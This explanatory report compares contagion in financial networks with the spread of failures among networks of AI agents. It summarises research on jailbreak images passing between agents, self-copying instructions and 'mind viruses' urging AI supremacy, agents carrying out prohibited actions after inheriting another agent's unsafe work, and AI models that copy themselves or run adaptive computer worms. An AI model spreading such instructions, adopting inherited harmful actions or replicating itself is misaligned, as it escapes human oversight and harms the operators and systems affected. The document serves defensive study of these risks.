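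In both the ring and the pairs, each region holds deposits in only one other, so counting connections would not reveal that the ring can lose all four regions while the pairs can lose at most two. The model also assumes that the banks had assigned this shock zero probability and had not prepared for it.

### Why a long calm is weak evidence of safety

When the borrower in the three-bank example has two lenders instead of one, both lenders survive a moderate loss, but both fail if the loss is severe. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), found the same pattern in a more general model, where dense connections make the system more stable if shocks are small enough but spread the damage once a shock exceeds a certain size.

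Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, call this tendency "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens. The mechanism resembles Watts's threshold model, in which people with many contacts are harder to convert. Suppose a bank's loans to other banks equal 20% of its assets, its capital equals 4%, and it recovers nothing from a failed borrower. If it has four equal borrowers, one failure costs it 5% of its assets and brings it down. If it has ten, each failure costs only 2%, so it takes three to bring the bank down. But a shock large enough to make three of one bank's borrowers fail will probably bring down many other lenders too, because each borrower owes money to several banks.

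R therefore depends on the size of the shock. When A borrows from two lenders, its bankruptcy causes no further failures if the lenders recover half their money, but two if they recover only a tenth. An analyst who had recorded only moderate shocks would have seen only single failures, and would have used the cluster-size formula to estimate R at zero. Gai and Kapadia make a similar argument that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to its future resilience.

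A long calm is also weak evidence of safety when large shocks are rare. Suppose shocks large enough to bring down a fragile system occur once every 50 years on average. The system has a 67% chance of getting through any 20 years unharmed. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be fragile or safe should still think, after 20 calm years, that there is a 40% chance it is fragile.

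AI agents that accept a claim only when several sources repeat it could have the same weakness, because years of isolated errors would not show what happens when several sources are wrong at once.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Banks and funds can also cause each other to fail without lending to each other. *Contagion in Financial Networks* points out that a default can lower the price of assets that other institutions own, which forces them to write down their holdings and can cause further defaults.

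Something similar appears to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007 to quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they balanced bets on rising shares with equal bets on falling ones so that movements of the whole market would cancel out. The financial press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

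Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. With total positions worth eight times the fund's capital, it lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday. The main US share index, the S&P 500, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall can't explain the losses on those two days.

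Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had bet against pushed their prices up. Funds with similar positions lost money and reduced those positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. Friday's rebound supports this account, because prices would recover once the forced trading stopped. Khandani and Lo call it tentative because they had only indirect evidence.

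A complete map of loans between these funds would not have shown this route, because the losses passed from fund to fund through prices. The funds' similar positions made them vulnerable to the same shocks, much as copies of one AI model can be, but one fund's losses also added to another's, which would not happen in a pure common-cause failure.

Several measures had been changing for years:

- **Crowding:** The average equity fund of this broad type managed $62 million in January 1994 and $229 million in July 2007, and there were many more such funds.
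- **Profitability:** The simulated strategy's average daily return, before borrowing, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007.
- **Borrowing:** To match the return available in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital, a fund in 2007 needed positions worth almost nine times its capital.
- **Correlation:** The returns of different types of hedge fund had become more closely related, especially after 2004.

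These changes would have given years of warning that a forced sale could cause widespread losses. In August 1998, when a crisis hit hedge funds that traded bonds, the simulated strategy was almost unaffected. By 2007, funds had more money in similar strategies and had probably borrowed more. But Khandani and Lo assembled this evidence after the losses, and they did not measure how often similar changes occur without a crisis.

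The dynamic warning was much shorter. Simulations in a follow-up paper by Khandani and Lo (2011), based on records of individual trades, suggest that funds were already reducing positions in July, that a 45-minute burst of selling occurred on 1 August, and that a longer one began on 6 August. Anyone who recognised the first burst as a warning would have had three trading days to respond. On 8 August, market-making firms, which normally buy when others need to sell, began temporarily withdrawing money, so there were fewer buyers when the funds most needed them.

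### Changes in interbank lending and credit

*Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli, 2013) used the kind of data that was missing for hedge funds. It studied 44 quarterly maps, from 1998 to 2008, showing which Dutch banks had exposures of more than €1.5 million to which others. The network had about 100 banks. Neither the number of banks nor the number of links changed unusually as the crisis approached.

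The share of links that ran in both directions stayed near 26% for most of the period, then fell by about 40% in 2008. The crisis was already under way by then, so the drop gave no warning.

An earlier change appeared when Squartini and colleagues compared each map with random networks in which every bank kept its actual number of lenders and borrowers. They measured the difference as:

**z = (observed number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation**

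For pairs of banks with links in both directions, z was small and steady until the end of 2004. It changed sign in the first quarter of 2005 and then kept moving further from zero, as such pairs became rarer than expected. The sign change came nearly two and a half years before the first signs of the crisis in August 2007 and about three years before the worst of it.

An analyst in 2005 would have had a much harder task, since only the start of the trend was visible and nobody knew which pattern mattered. The researchers also examined 13 patterns of links among three banks. One of them, a loop of one-way exposures, was unusually common from mid-2000 to the end of 2004, and they call it the earliest precursor. With that many patterns, some would probably look unusual before any crisis. The study covers one country and one crisis, so it can't show how often the same changes would give a false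 alarm.

One warning sign of a banking crisis is the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which credit, as a share of a country's GDP, exceeds its long-term trend. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, treat a gap above a chosen threshold as a warning, and count the warning as correct if a banking crisis occurs within the next three years. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) found that the gap and the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, consistently outperformed the other measures it tested.

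BIS studies often summarise an indicator's performance with a noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet periods with an alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis periods with one. Because crises are rare, an indicator with a low ratio can still give many false alarms. If it gives alarms in 75% of pre-crisis quarters and 15% of quiet ones, its ratio is only 0.2. But if one quarter in ten precedes a crisis, 64% of those alarms are false.

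The gap also depends on how analysts calculate the trend. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the trend should follow recent credit much more closely than it does in the standard calculation. The 2008 crisis did not dominate their results. Analysts of AI agents would have to choose such settings using only a few years of incidents.

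### Warning signs in market prices

Several researchers have tested whether markets show critical slowing down before crashes. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal and colleagues looked for it in 115 years of daily Dow Jones index values. Autocorrelation, which should rise if the market recovers more slowly from shocks, showed no strong trend before any crash. Variance did rise strongly, which they interpret as a sign that the shocks themselves had become stronger.

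The paper reports 16 periods in which variance rose strongly. Nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms, five of them between 1945 and 1970. Variance rose before all four major crashes in the record, in 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. By the paper's dates, the lead times ranged from about two months before the 1973 oil shock to just over four years before the 2000 crash.

This record is better than chance but weaker than it looks. With lead times as long as four years, a signal on a random date would have had roughly a 30% chance of preceding one of the eight crises. Four of those crises were minor, and each signal was matched with the nearest recorded crisis, which made matches easier to find. If only the major crashes count, five of the 16 signals were correct. The result also depends on the measure. Volatility as traders commonly calculate it, from daily returns, did not rise consistently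 before the 2000 crash in the Dow.

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) examined the 200 trading days before four crises. The table gives the trend in each warning sign on a scale from −1 (a consistent fall) to +1 (a consistent rise). Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the two rise and fall together. The TED spread measures how risky banks consider loans to each other, and the VIX measures how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate.

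| Crisis | Data | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | +0.78 | +0.39 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng index | −0.29 | +0.78 |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ index | −0.67 | +0.50 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread | +0.49 | −0.86 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Critical slowing down should raise both autocorrelation and variance, but Diks and colleagues found that both rose only before Black Monday. Guttal and colleagues found no slowing before that crash. They found that the variance of the S&P 500 rose before the 2008 crash, whereas Diks and colleagues found that its standard deviation fell. The likely reason is that the two studies used different windows. Guttal and colleagues calculated each value over 500 days and stopped at the market's peak for the year,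 while Diks and colleagues used 100 days and continued until shortly before the crash in September. An analyst in 2008 would have had no good way to know which window to trust.

### Why warnings went unused or lost value

Regulators often lacked the data they needed. Khandani and Lo noted in 2007 that the network of credit relationships around hedge funds was largely unmapped, so nobody could have repeated the three-bank calculation for the real funds. Where regulators know only each bank's total lending and borrowing, they can estimate the individual loans by assuming that the network is as random as those totals allow. Squartini and colleagues showed that this estimate hides the warning they found, because the warning consisted of departures from such a random network. Counts of the messages each AI agent sends and receives likewise cannot replace a record of who sent what to whom.

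An indicator can also miss a build-up when activity moves outside what it measures. American Banker's *Regulators Snub Sign That May Predict Next Crisis, BIS Says* reports that a credit gap based only on bank lending showed nothing unusual in the United Kingdom before the crisis. Much of the growth in lending had come through securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. A gap based on credit from all sources gave a warning, and it did not produce significantly more false alarms across the whole BIS study.

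Regulators began using the credit gap to guide banks' capital requirements only after the crisis, so the British case doesn't show that banks were trying to avoid the indicator. But once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to avoid it. If a company limited the number of messages between its agents, for example, developers might have the agents exchange information through shared files instead. The message count would then fall while the actual number of contacts stayed the same.

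The hedge funds are a clearer case of adaptation. As their strategies became less profitable, managers typically borrowed more to maintain the returns investors expected. Investors who judged a fund by its returns would have seen little change while its exposure to a sudden loss grew.

Acting on an early warning can also be expensive. One of Guttal and colleagues' signals began in December 1995, more than four years before the dot-com crash. The Dow more than doubled before its peak in January 2000, and it stayed above its 1995 level even after the crash. Someone who sold at the first signal and stayed out of the market would have done worse than someone who held their shares through the crash. Regulators face a similar problem when they require banks to hold extra capital for years before a crisis that may not come. Drehmann and Juselius note that the costs and benefits of such measures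 are hard to assess, which makes it hard to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

Responding to a failure can spread it. In August 2007, many funds reduced their positions after two days of heavy losses. This was prudent for each fund, but so many did it at once that they deepened Thursday's losses, and the funds that had sold missed part of Friday's rebound. Operators of AI agents could make a similar mistake if they all responded to one alarm by moving their work to the same backup service. To avoid it, they would need to plan which of them moves first and how much extra work the backup can take.

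## How do connections between agents affect spread?

Every connection gives a failure another agent to reach, but the number of connections predicts spread poorly. Spread also depends on which agents have the connections, which way information flows, and how readily each model adopts what it reads.

Two agents are connected if one's output can become the other's input, most obviously through messages. Delegation usually creates a link in each direction, because the delegating agent sends instructions and later reads the result. Agents that read and write the same file are connected even if they never exchange a message. Shared services can also connect agents by accident, as happened with the two supposedly separate environments that Wu and colleagues tested. A map of connections should therefore be based on records of what agents read, since a design diagram will miss some links.

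### From random pairs to fixed layouts

An early model of spread between language-model agents left out layout altogether. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated agents that could read images and that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents asked questions and the other half answered. A questioner that held an image altered by an attacker could pass it to its partner, and the image could make both behave harmfully. If c is the share of agents that hold the image, it changes each round by:

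**βc(1 − c)/2 − γc**

β is the chance that an affected questioner passes the image to an unaffected partner, and γ is the chance that an affected agent recovers in a given round. The image spreads only if β is more than 2γ. This is the familiar condition that R must exceed 1, because an affected agent asks questions in half of the rounds and stays affected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ).

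Above the threshold, the affected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With a β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.1, R is 1.5 and the share is one third. If the agents chatted twice as often and recovered at the same rate, R would be 3 and the share would be two thirds.

The time an image takes to reach a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every contact passes on the image and no agent recovers, reaching the same share takes about 14 more rounds among a billion agents than among a million. In simulations by Gu and colleagues with 256 agents, an image placed in one agent reached nearly all of them within 24 rounds. Their million-agent simulation took fewer than 32 rounds, but it started with 1,024 affected agents to save computing time.

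In some failed attacks, the image kept spreading while the agents that held it mostly stopped misbehaving. An operator who counted only misbehaving agents would have missed most of the transmission.

Real agents rarely interact at random. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, found that self-copying instructions succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, arranged six copies of the model Grok 4.3 in three different network layouts and started a false claim in one copy.

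| Contacts per agent | New cases caused by the first agent | Share of its contacts that adopted the claim | Share of other agents affected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The adoption rate stayed the same, so the extra contacts alone raised the number of new cases from below 1 to above 1. But the claim still stopped spreading after reaching a third of the other agents. In a team of six, the first agent can expose everyone at once, which leaves few new agents for later cases to reach. The final shares come from only 12 of the 36 tasks.

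More contacts raise R only if they bring more communication. Niu and colleagues prove that if all agents are equally susceptible and each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, R is the same however the agents are connected. An agent that has time for ten conversations a day has ten whether it knows 20 colleagues or 200. But an agent that copies every report to all its colleagues exposes twice as many if it has twice as many colleagues. Agents can send copies with almost no effort, so this second pattern is probably common.

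Agents can also use connections to catch errors, so cutting connections can make them less accurate. In one worked example, each agent is right 65% of the time on its own and needs a majority vote with 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. If one exposure in three leads to adoption, an evenly connected network stays below the threshold for spread with up to 24 contacts per agent, so agents can have the 16 they need. If two exposures in three lead to adoption, the limit is 12, and no network can both reach 90% accuracy and stay below the threshold. The example assumes that agents make independent errors. Copies of one model often make the same errors, so extra contacts would improve their accuracy less.

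### Spread over several hops

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed laboratory evidence. It studies ideas that lead agents that adopt them to pass them on, and uses an automated search to find wordings that spread. The ideas range from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

One experiment used teams of six coding agents. One agent in each team started with an idea and could only send messages. In the fully connected layout, it could message all five other agents. In the two-hop layout, it could message only one, which could message the other four. A separate model read the notes each agent had saved, and the researchers counted an agent as affected only if its notes clearly advocated the idea.

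Far fewer agents adopted the ideas in the two-hop layout, mostly because the ideas failed at the second hop. The researchers had refined the wordings in fully connected teams, which may explain part of the difference. But having to pass through one agent to reach the rest would reduce spread anyway. Suppose each agent has a chance p of passing the idea to another. An agent that can message all five others directly affects 5p of them on average. If it can message only one, which then messages the other four, the average is p + 4p². At a p of 0.5, that is 2.5 agents compared with 1.5. At 0.2, it is 1 compared with 0.36, so the extra hop reduces spread by a larger proportion when adoption is low.

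The researchers tested longer paths with chains of up to ten hops. At each hop, an affected agent exchanged messages with a new agent, and then both lost their conversation history and kept only their files. If the new agent had adopted the idea, it went on to meet another. The idea can keep growing if each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, which means R is above 1.

When an idea included an instruction to perform a specific action, agents that had caught it passed it on in about half of their meetings, so more than two meetings each would be enough for the number of agents with the idea to grow. The rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed mostly constant.

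The 1/p rule counts only contacts with unaffected agents. Every meeting in the chains was with an unaffected agent, but in a closed team, an affected agent soon has none left to meet. The content can also change as it spreads. Some ideologies faded over several hops while the message that carried them spread just as well, so a monitor that searched for the original idea would have shown a decline even though transmission had not slowed.

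Models differed greatly, and not simply by capability:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** refused to pass on any of the action ideas, even when the researchers had placed them in its own instructions.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** was very resistant, but less so when its instructions gave it no defined character.
- **GPT-5.4** was about as susceptible to the action ideas as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the coding teams, both rejected the idea of AI supremacy, which Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 adopted.

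The results for GPT-5.4 show that a model's resistance to one failure can be a poor guide to its resistance to another.

Agents with no task or defined role were the most susceptible. Work protected agents mainly because affected ones became absorbed in their project files and forgot to pass on the idea. Agents also trusted messages less when they believed they were on a social network. On a simulated network, the automated search found no idea that spread well through posts alone, because reposts diluted the idea and had to compete with unrelated posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise found that probably no such idea had spread successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. A link through a crowded feed should therefore count for less than a direct conversation.

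A short warning made agents almost completely immune. It described self-spreading ideas and told agents to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the action ideas spread among agents with this warning, and some of those agents persuaded the affected agent to delete the idea from its files. The researchers then tried more than 150 new wordings designed to overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first hop.

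If adoption is close to zero, R stays below 1 for almost any number of contacts. But the warning works because these ideas need an explicit instruction to spread, and an ordinary mistake can spread without one. The warning would probably not protect a purchasing agent that acts on a misread sales forecast, because the agent has no reason to suspect anything.

### The position of committed agents

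A group of agents can also overturn a population's existing consensus. The smallest share of the population that can do this is called the critical mass. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured it with the naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions.

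The researchers used policies extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy lists the probability that the model chooses each word, for every possible memory. Sampling from this list takes much less computation than running the model, so they could simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

In the critical mass tests, 10,000 agents started with the same word, except for a committed group that always used the other. The table gives the median critical mass on the most uneven network, where the average agent had about nine contacts and the largest hubs had up to 100. A link end is one agent's side of a link, so an agent with 50 contacts has 50 link ends. The last column is calculated from the published degrees (numbers of contacts).

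| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Share of all link ends they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | about 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 35% | about 16% |

The number of committed agents varies more than tenfold, but their share of link ends hardly changes. This is probably because a population tips when committed agents make up a large enough share of everyone's contacts. On a more even network, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, and the shares of link ends were again nearly equal, at about 13%. These medians cover many combinations of model and word pair. In some, a few committed agents were enough to change the word, while in others it changed only when the whole population was committed.

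Many earlier tests used well-mixed agent populations, in which any agent could meet any other. These tests can overstate robustness because no agent is better connected than the rest, so they can't show how few committed agents would be enough to shift the population if those agents were hubs.

Fixed contacts can also make a population easier to tip when the committed agents are placed at random. For Phi-4, overturning the model's preferred word took 29% committed agents in a well-mixed population but only 13% when each agent had four fixed contacts. One plausible reason is that random placement gives some agents more committed contacts than others. If 10% of agents are committed, everyone in a well-mixed population hears the new word about 10% of the time. With four fixed contacts each, about 5% of agents have at least two committed contacts and hear it at least half the time. These agents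 may switch early, and their neighbours then hear the new word more often too.

This second effect is less reliable than the first. The order of the three positions was the same in every condition, but critical mass fell steadily from well-mixed to sparse networks in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction of change. For Llama, the critical mass for replacing the preferred word rose from 24% of agents in the well-mixed population to 31% in the sparse one.

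Changes may also appear early in hubs. In populations that started with no agreed word, agents with four or five contacts typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach the same rate of agreement. The hubs' lead was small given how many more interactions they had.

The percentages may not apply to current agents. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and choosing between two words is far simpler than deciding whether to trust another agent's code.

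### What tests of single agents can forecast

Some failures spread to an agent only after several of its contacts are affected. Operators can detect these failures by testing how an agent responds to every possible number of affected contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* for agents deciding whether to share a political post. They told the model how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those supported the post, and asked for its decision 200 times for each combination.

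Let f(m, k) be the chance that an agent with k contacts shares the post when m of them have shared it. In their simulations, an agent decided again each time another contact shared. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is:

**F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))**

For example, suppose an agent that hasn't yet shared has a 10% chance of sharing after its first contact shares, 20% after the second and 40% after the third. It then has a 57% chance of sharing by the third. Standard cascade theory then uses F and the distribution of contacts to calculate how many agents will share in total.

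The forecasts closely matched simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The match included the tipping point, the starting share of agents at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. On one network where agents had an average of five contacts, the tipping point ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the post. An operator who tested agents with only one post could therefore badly misjudge the tipping point for another.

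Forecasts failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1% of the time. When the same fraction had shared but the agent had 100 contacts, it shared 20% to 94% of the time. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, but for an agent with 152 contacts, about 10% was enough. Agents with many contacts are therefore more easily led to share than they would be in Watts's model, where every agent needs the same fraction of its contacts to share first.

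On a network with large hubs, a forecast based on the average response predicted that a tiny starting group would set off a large cascade, but the true tipping points were 6% to 15% of agents. On a sparse network, the same method missed a cascade. A post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of agents to 73% because agents with few contacts often shared it after seeing a single contact do so. Baumann and Starnini show that the size of such errors can't be calculated from the network alone, so there is no general correction factor.

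The close match is less surprising given that the tests recorded everything that could affect the agents' decisions. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Deployed agents also respond to who sent a message, the arguments in it and what they remember. The study used one small model, Mistral 7B, and needed about two million queries for each post.

Operators should test agents in the situations they will face, including several affected sources at once and the numbers of contacts found in the real system. If a forecast of spread based on these tests matches a trial with connected agents, the operator can use it to compare layouts. If it doesn't, the agents are responding to something the tests left out.

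### Quantities to track

The percolation threshold falls as degree (the number of connections per agent) becomes more uneven, so operators should track the variance of degree as well as the average. Estimating the variance from a sample is risky because the sample can miss the few hubs that account for most of it. In the earlier hub network, where one agent in ten is a hub, a random sample of 20 agents has a 12% chance of containing no hubs.

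For each agent, operators should count separately how many agents it reads from and how many read from it. An agent with 1,000 readers can't pick up a failure from other agents if it reads nothing they produce. Hubs are dangerous when they both read from many agents and write to many, as a coordinator does when it collects and assigns work.

An operator with a full map of the links between agents can replace each link with the average number of cases that one agent would cause in the other before correction. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is R. Calculating R can reveal the danger of joining two groups that are safe on their own. Suppose each case in a team causes 0.6 further cases within the team. If two such teams begin to read each other's work, and each case also causes 0.5 cases in the other team, R rises from 0.6 to 1.1. If only one team reads the other's work, R stays at 0.6,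 because the failure can't return to the team it came from.

An operator who doesn't know the adoption rates can still use the map to compare designs. If adoption and correction stay the same, a new connection that raises the eigenvalue by 30% also raises R by 30%. The matrix must leave out each agent's influence on itself. *Contagion Networks* (2026) sets that influence to 1, so its eigenvalue is always at least 1 and can't distinguish safe networks from dangerous ones. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

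**A failure spreads faster when a larger share of agents reads the same resource.** Suppose 400 of 1,000 agents read a shared file, and each affected agent has a 10% chance of writing the failure into it before correction. If each reader then has a 5% chance of adopting the failure, R (the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect) starts at 0.1 × 400 × 0.05 = 2. R falls below 1 if fewer than 200 agents read the file. If the population doubles and the same share reads the file, R doubles.

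Nine out of ten affected agents in this example write nothing to the file, so most incidents end with a single agent even though R is 2. If only one reader in ten had permission to write to the file, R would fall to 0.2. But an error that enters the file from outside would still reach all 400 readers and cause about 20 failures.

**The size of the largest connected group** is the upper limit on how far a failure can travel through the mapped connections. A sudden increase is a useful warning that a new service or coordinator has linked previously separate groups. A high value alone is weak evidence that a failure will spread. *MoltGraph* (2026) mapped 11,874 agents on Moltbook over 30 days and found 97–99% of the network in one connected group, yet self-spreading ideas apparently failed to spread there.

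The structure of a network of agents can show how hard it would be to contain a failure. On Moltbook, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that removing random agents left the main group largely intact, but removing the most connected ones quickly broke it up. Operators can run the same test on a map of their own system to find which agents they would need to isolate first.

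A map of which agents read each other's work over a month can overstate how far a failure could spread, because it doesn't show the order of the readings. If agent B reads A's work on Monday and C reads B's on Tuesday, a failure can pass from A to C. If C reads B's work before B reads A's, it can't, but the map looks the same. Timestamps on each connection let an operator count only the paths that a failure could have followed.

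## How does greater autonomy affect spread?

Greater autonomy usually gives a failure more time and contacts before a person intervenes, so R tends to rise even if the agents' connections stay the same. However, a more capable agent may recognise a bad strategy and drop it, which lowers R. Experiments show that agents often continue unsafe work they inherit and that some can copy themselves to other machines, but these experiments did not measure R.

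### Time between checks

Longer runs give an agent more chances to start a failure, which adds first cases but doesn't by itself change R. Longer runs also raise R, because an affected agent exchanges more messages and files before anyone looks at its work. The agent may also look for new contacts, as agents did in the July 2026 break-in when they used an unsanctioned message board.

Suppose an affected agent contacts two unaffected agents an hour, one contact in ten leads to adoption, and the failure lasts until a person next checks the agent. Each agent has its own schedule of checks, so a newly affected agent is, on average, halfway between two of them. If T is the number of hours between checks:

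**R = 2 × 0.1 × T/2 = 0.1T**

| Hours between checks | Average hours until correction | R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 12 | 2.4 |

R rises above 1 when checks are more than ten hours apart. A company that went from checking every eight hours to every twelve would pass that threshold without changing its model or adding a connection. It might not notice anything at first, because most single cases would still die out.

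Checks that miss failures have the same effect as less frequent checks. If reviewers working at eight-hour intervals catch only 80% of failures at each check, the average time to correction rises from four hours to six, and R is again 1.2. If operators instead checked every agent at the same moment and caught every case, the failure could not persist however long the interval, although it might reach many agents before the check.

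Approval checkpoints lower the adoption probability. A company that gives its agents more freedom may both remove these checkpoints and lengthen the interval between checks. If the adoption probability rose from 10% to 15% and the interval from 8 hours to 12, R would rise from 0.8 to 1.8.

### Can agents correct themselves?

The agents in this example never notice their own errors. Suppose an affected agent were equally likely to notice its error at any moment, and would take 12 hours on average if nobody checked it. With human checks every 12 hours, the failure would then last 4.4 hours on average instead of six, and R would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9. R depends more on self-correction when people check less often. With no human checks, R would stay below 1 only if agents corrected themselves within five hours on average.

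The evidence on self-correction is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes made their reasoning worse by revising it, and other research in which revision improved it under particular prompts. They also cite a finding that teams of agents can cope better with faulty members when agents challenge one another's work or an inspector reviews their messages.

More capable agents are not necessarily more resistant to adopting a failure. In the tests of self-spreading ideas described earlier, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to some of the ideas as a smaller model. A capable agent that does adopt a failure could also be better at finding new contacts and persuading them.

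### What agents do with inherited work

Long tasks often pass from one agent or session to another, and the new agent has to decide whether to trust the work so far. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested this in September 2026 with RogueHandoff-20, the set of 20 simulated tasks introduced earlier. The tasks included paying customer refunds, processing medical data and shutting down a model.

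In each task, the agent had two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that carried out a prohibited action, and a fourth that completed the job safely. When the agent inherited unsafe work, the history from the model with weakened safeguards ended with the command for the prohibited action. The researchers had removed the result, so the command appeared not to have run yet. They judged harm by a protected log of what the agent itself did next, so merely saying it would behave badly did not count.

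The table shows how often each model took the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct request for the harmful act | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen results come from the same modified model that generated the unsafe histories, which probably explains why it complied with so many direct requests. Excluding Qwen, the range after inheriting unsafe work is 40–85%.

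GLM-5.3 took the prohibited action in four of the 20 tasks when asked directly, and in the same four tasks plus seven others when it inherited the work. A safety test based on direct requests would therefore underestimate how readily this model adopts another agent's failure. A model that an outside provider labelled GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap, with 21% for direct requests and 53% for inherited work, although the researchers had to present the history to it in a different format.

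They also gave two of the models only part of the history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took prohibited actions 85% of the time after seeing all of it, but never after seeing about a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. It didn't complete any of the 60 partial-history tasks safely, though. It ran out of time in 22 and left 38 unresolved, so the lack of prohibited actions reflects inaction more than resistance.

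GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in six of its 60 partial tasks, and in all six the history broke off just after a complete command. It caused none in the 38 tasks where the history broke off partway through reasoning or ordinary text. This suggests that harm is much more likely to spread through a ready-made action than through an unfinished plan, though the researchers did not vary the two independently. They propose that agents get new authorisation before carrying out an inherited action, but have not tested this.

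The results have several limits as evidence about spread:

- **Few tests:** Each model attempted each task once under each condition. Even if all the tasks were equally risky, no harm in 20 normal tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the experiment can't show how rarely agents start failures.
- **Constructed exposures:** The researchers placed the artificial histories directly in the agent's context. Agents may respond differently to messages that arrive in ordinary work.
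- **No observed chain:** Each test covered one handover. No agent found another agent, passed on an unsafe plan and caused it to affect a third.

Wu and colleagues separately tested data passing between two environments, but they provided the address themselves and no AI model took part, so the test doesn't demonstrate the missing chain.

### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that copies itself can start each copy with the same instructions, so it can spread without persuading another agent. R is then the number of working copies each copy makes before someone removes it.

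Whether AI models can copy themselves without human help depends on how much of the process a test includes. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had done so. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used broader tests that included obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. None of the seven leading models it examined could yet do every part.

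Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a 2026 study in which models had to break into another computer and copy themselves there. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a freely available model to plan a separate attack on each machine. CyberMaterial reports that it compromised 27 of 33 systems in a simulated company network over seven days. If it started from one machine, the number of compromised machines doubled about every day and a half, far slower than Slammer's 8.5 seconds. But this worm can try other flaws if one is patched, which Slammer could not do, so a count of machines with one particular flaw would be a poorer warning sign for it.

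Mogensen (2026) explains in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the experiment took place in an isolated virtual environment. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told her that it was a "wake-up call" but that AI can also help defenders repair the same weaknesses.

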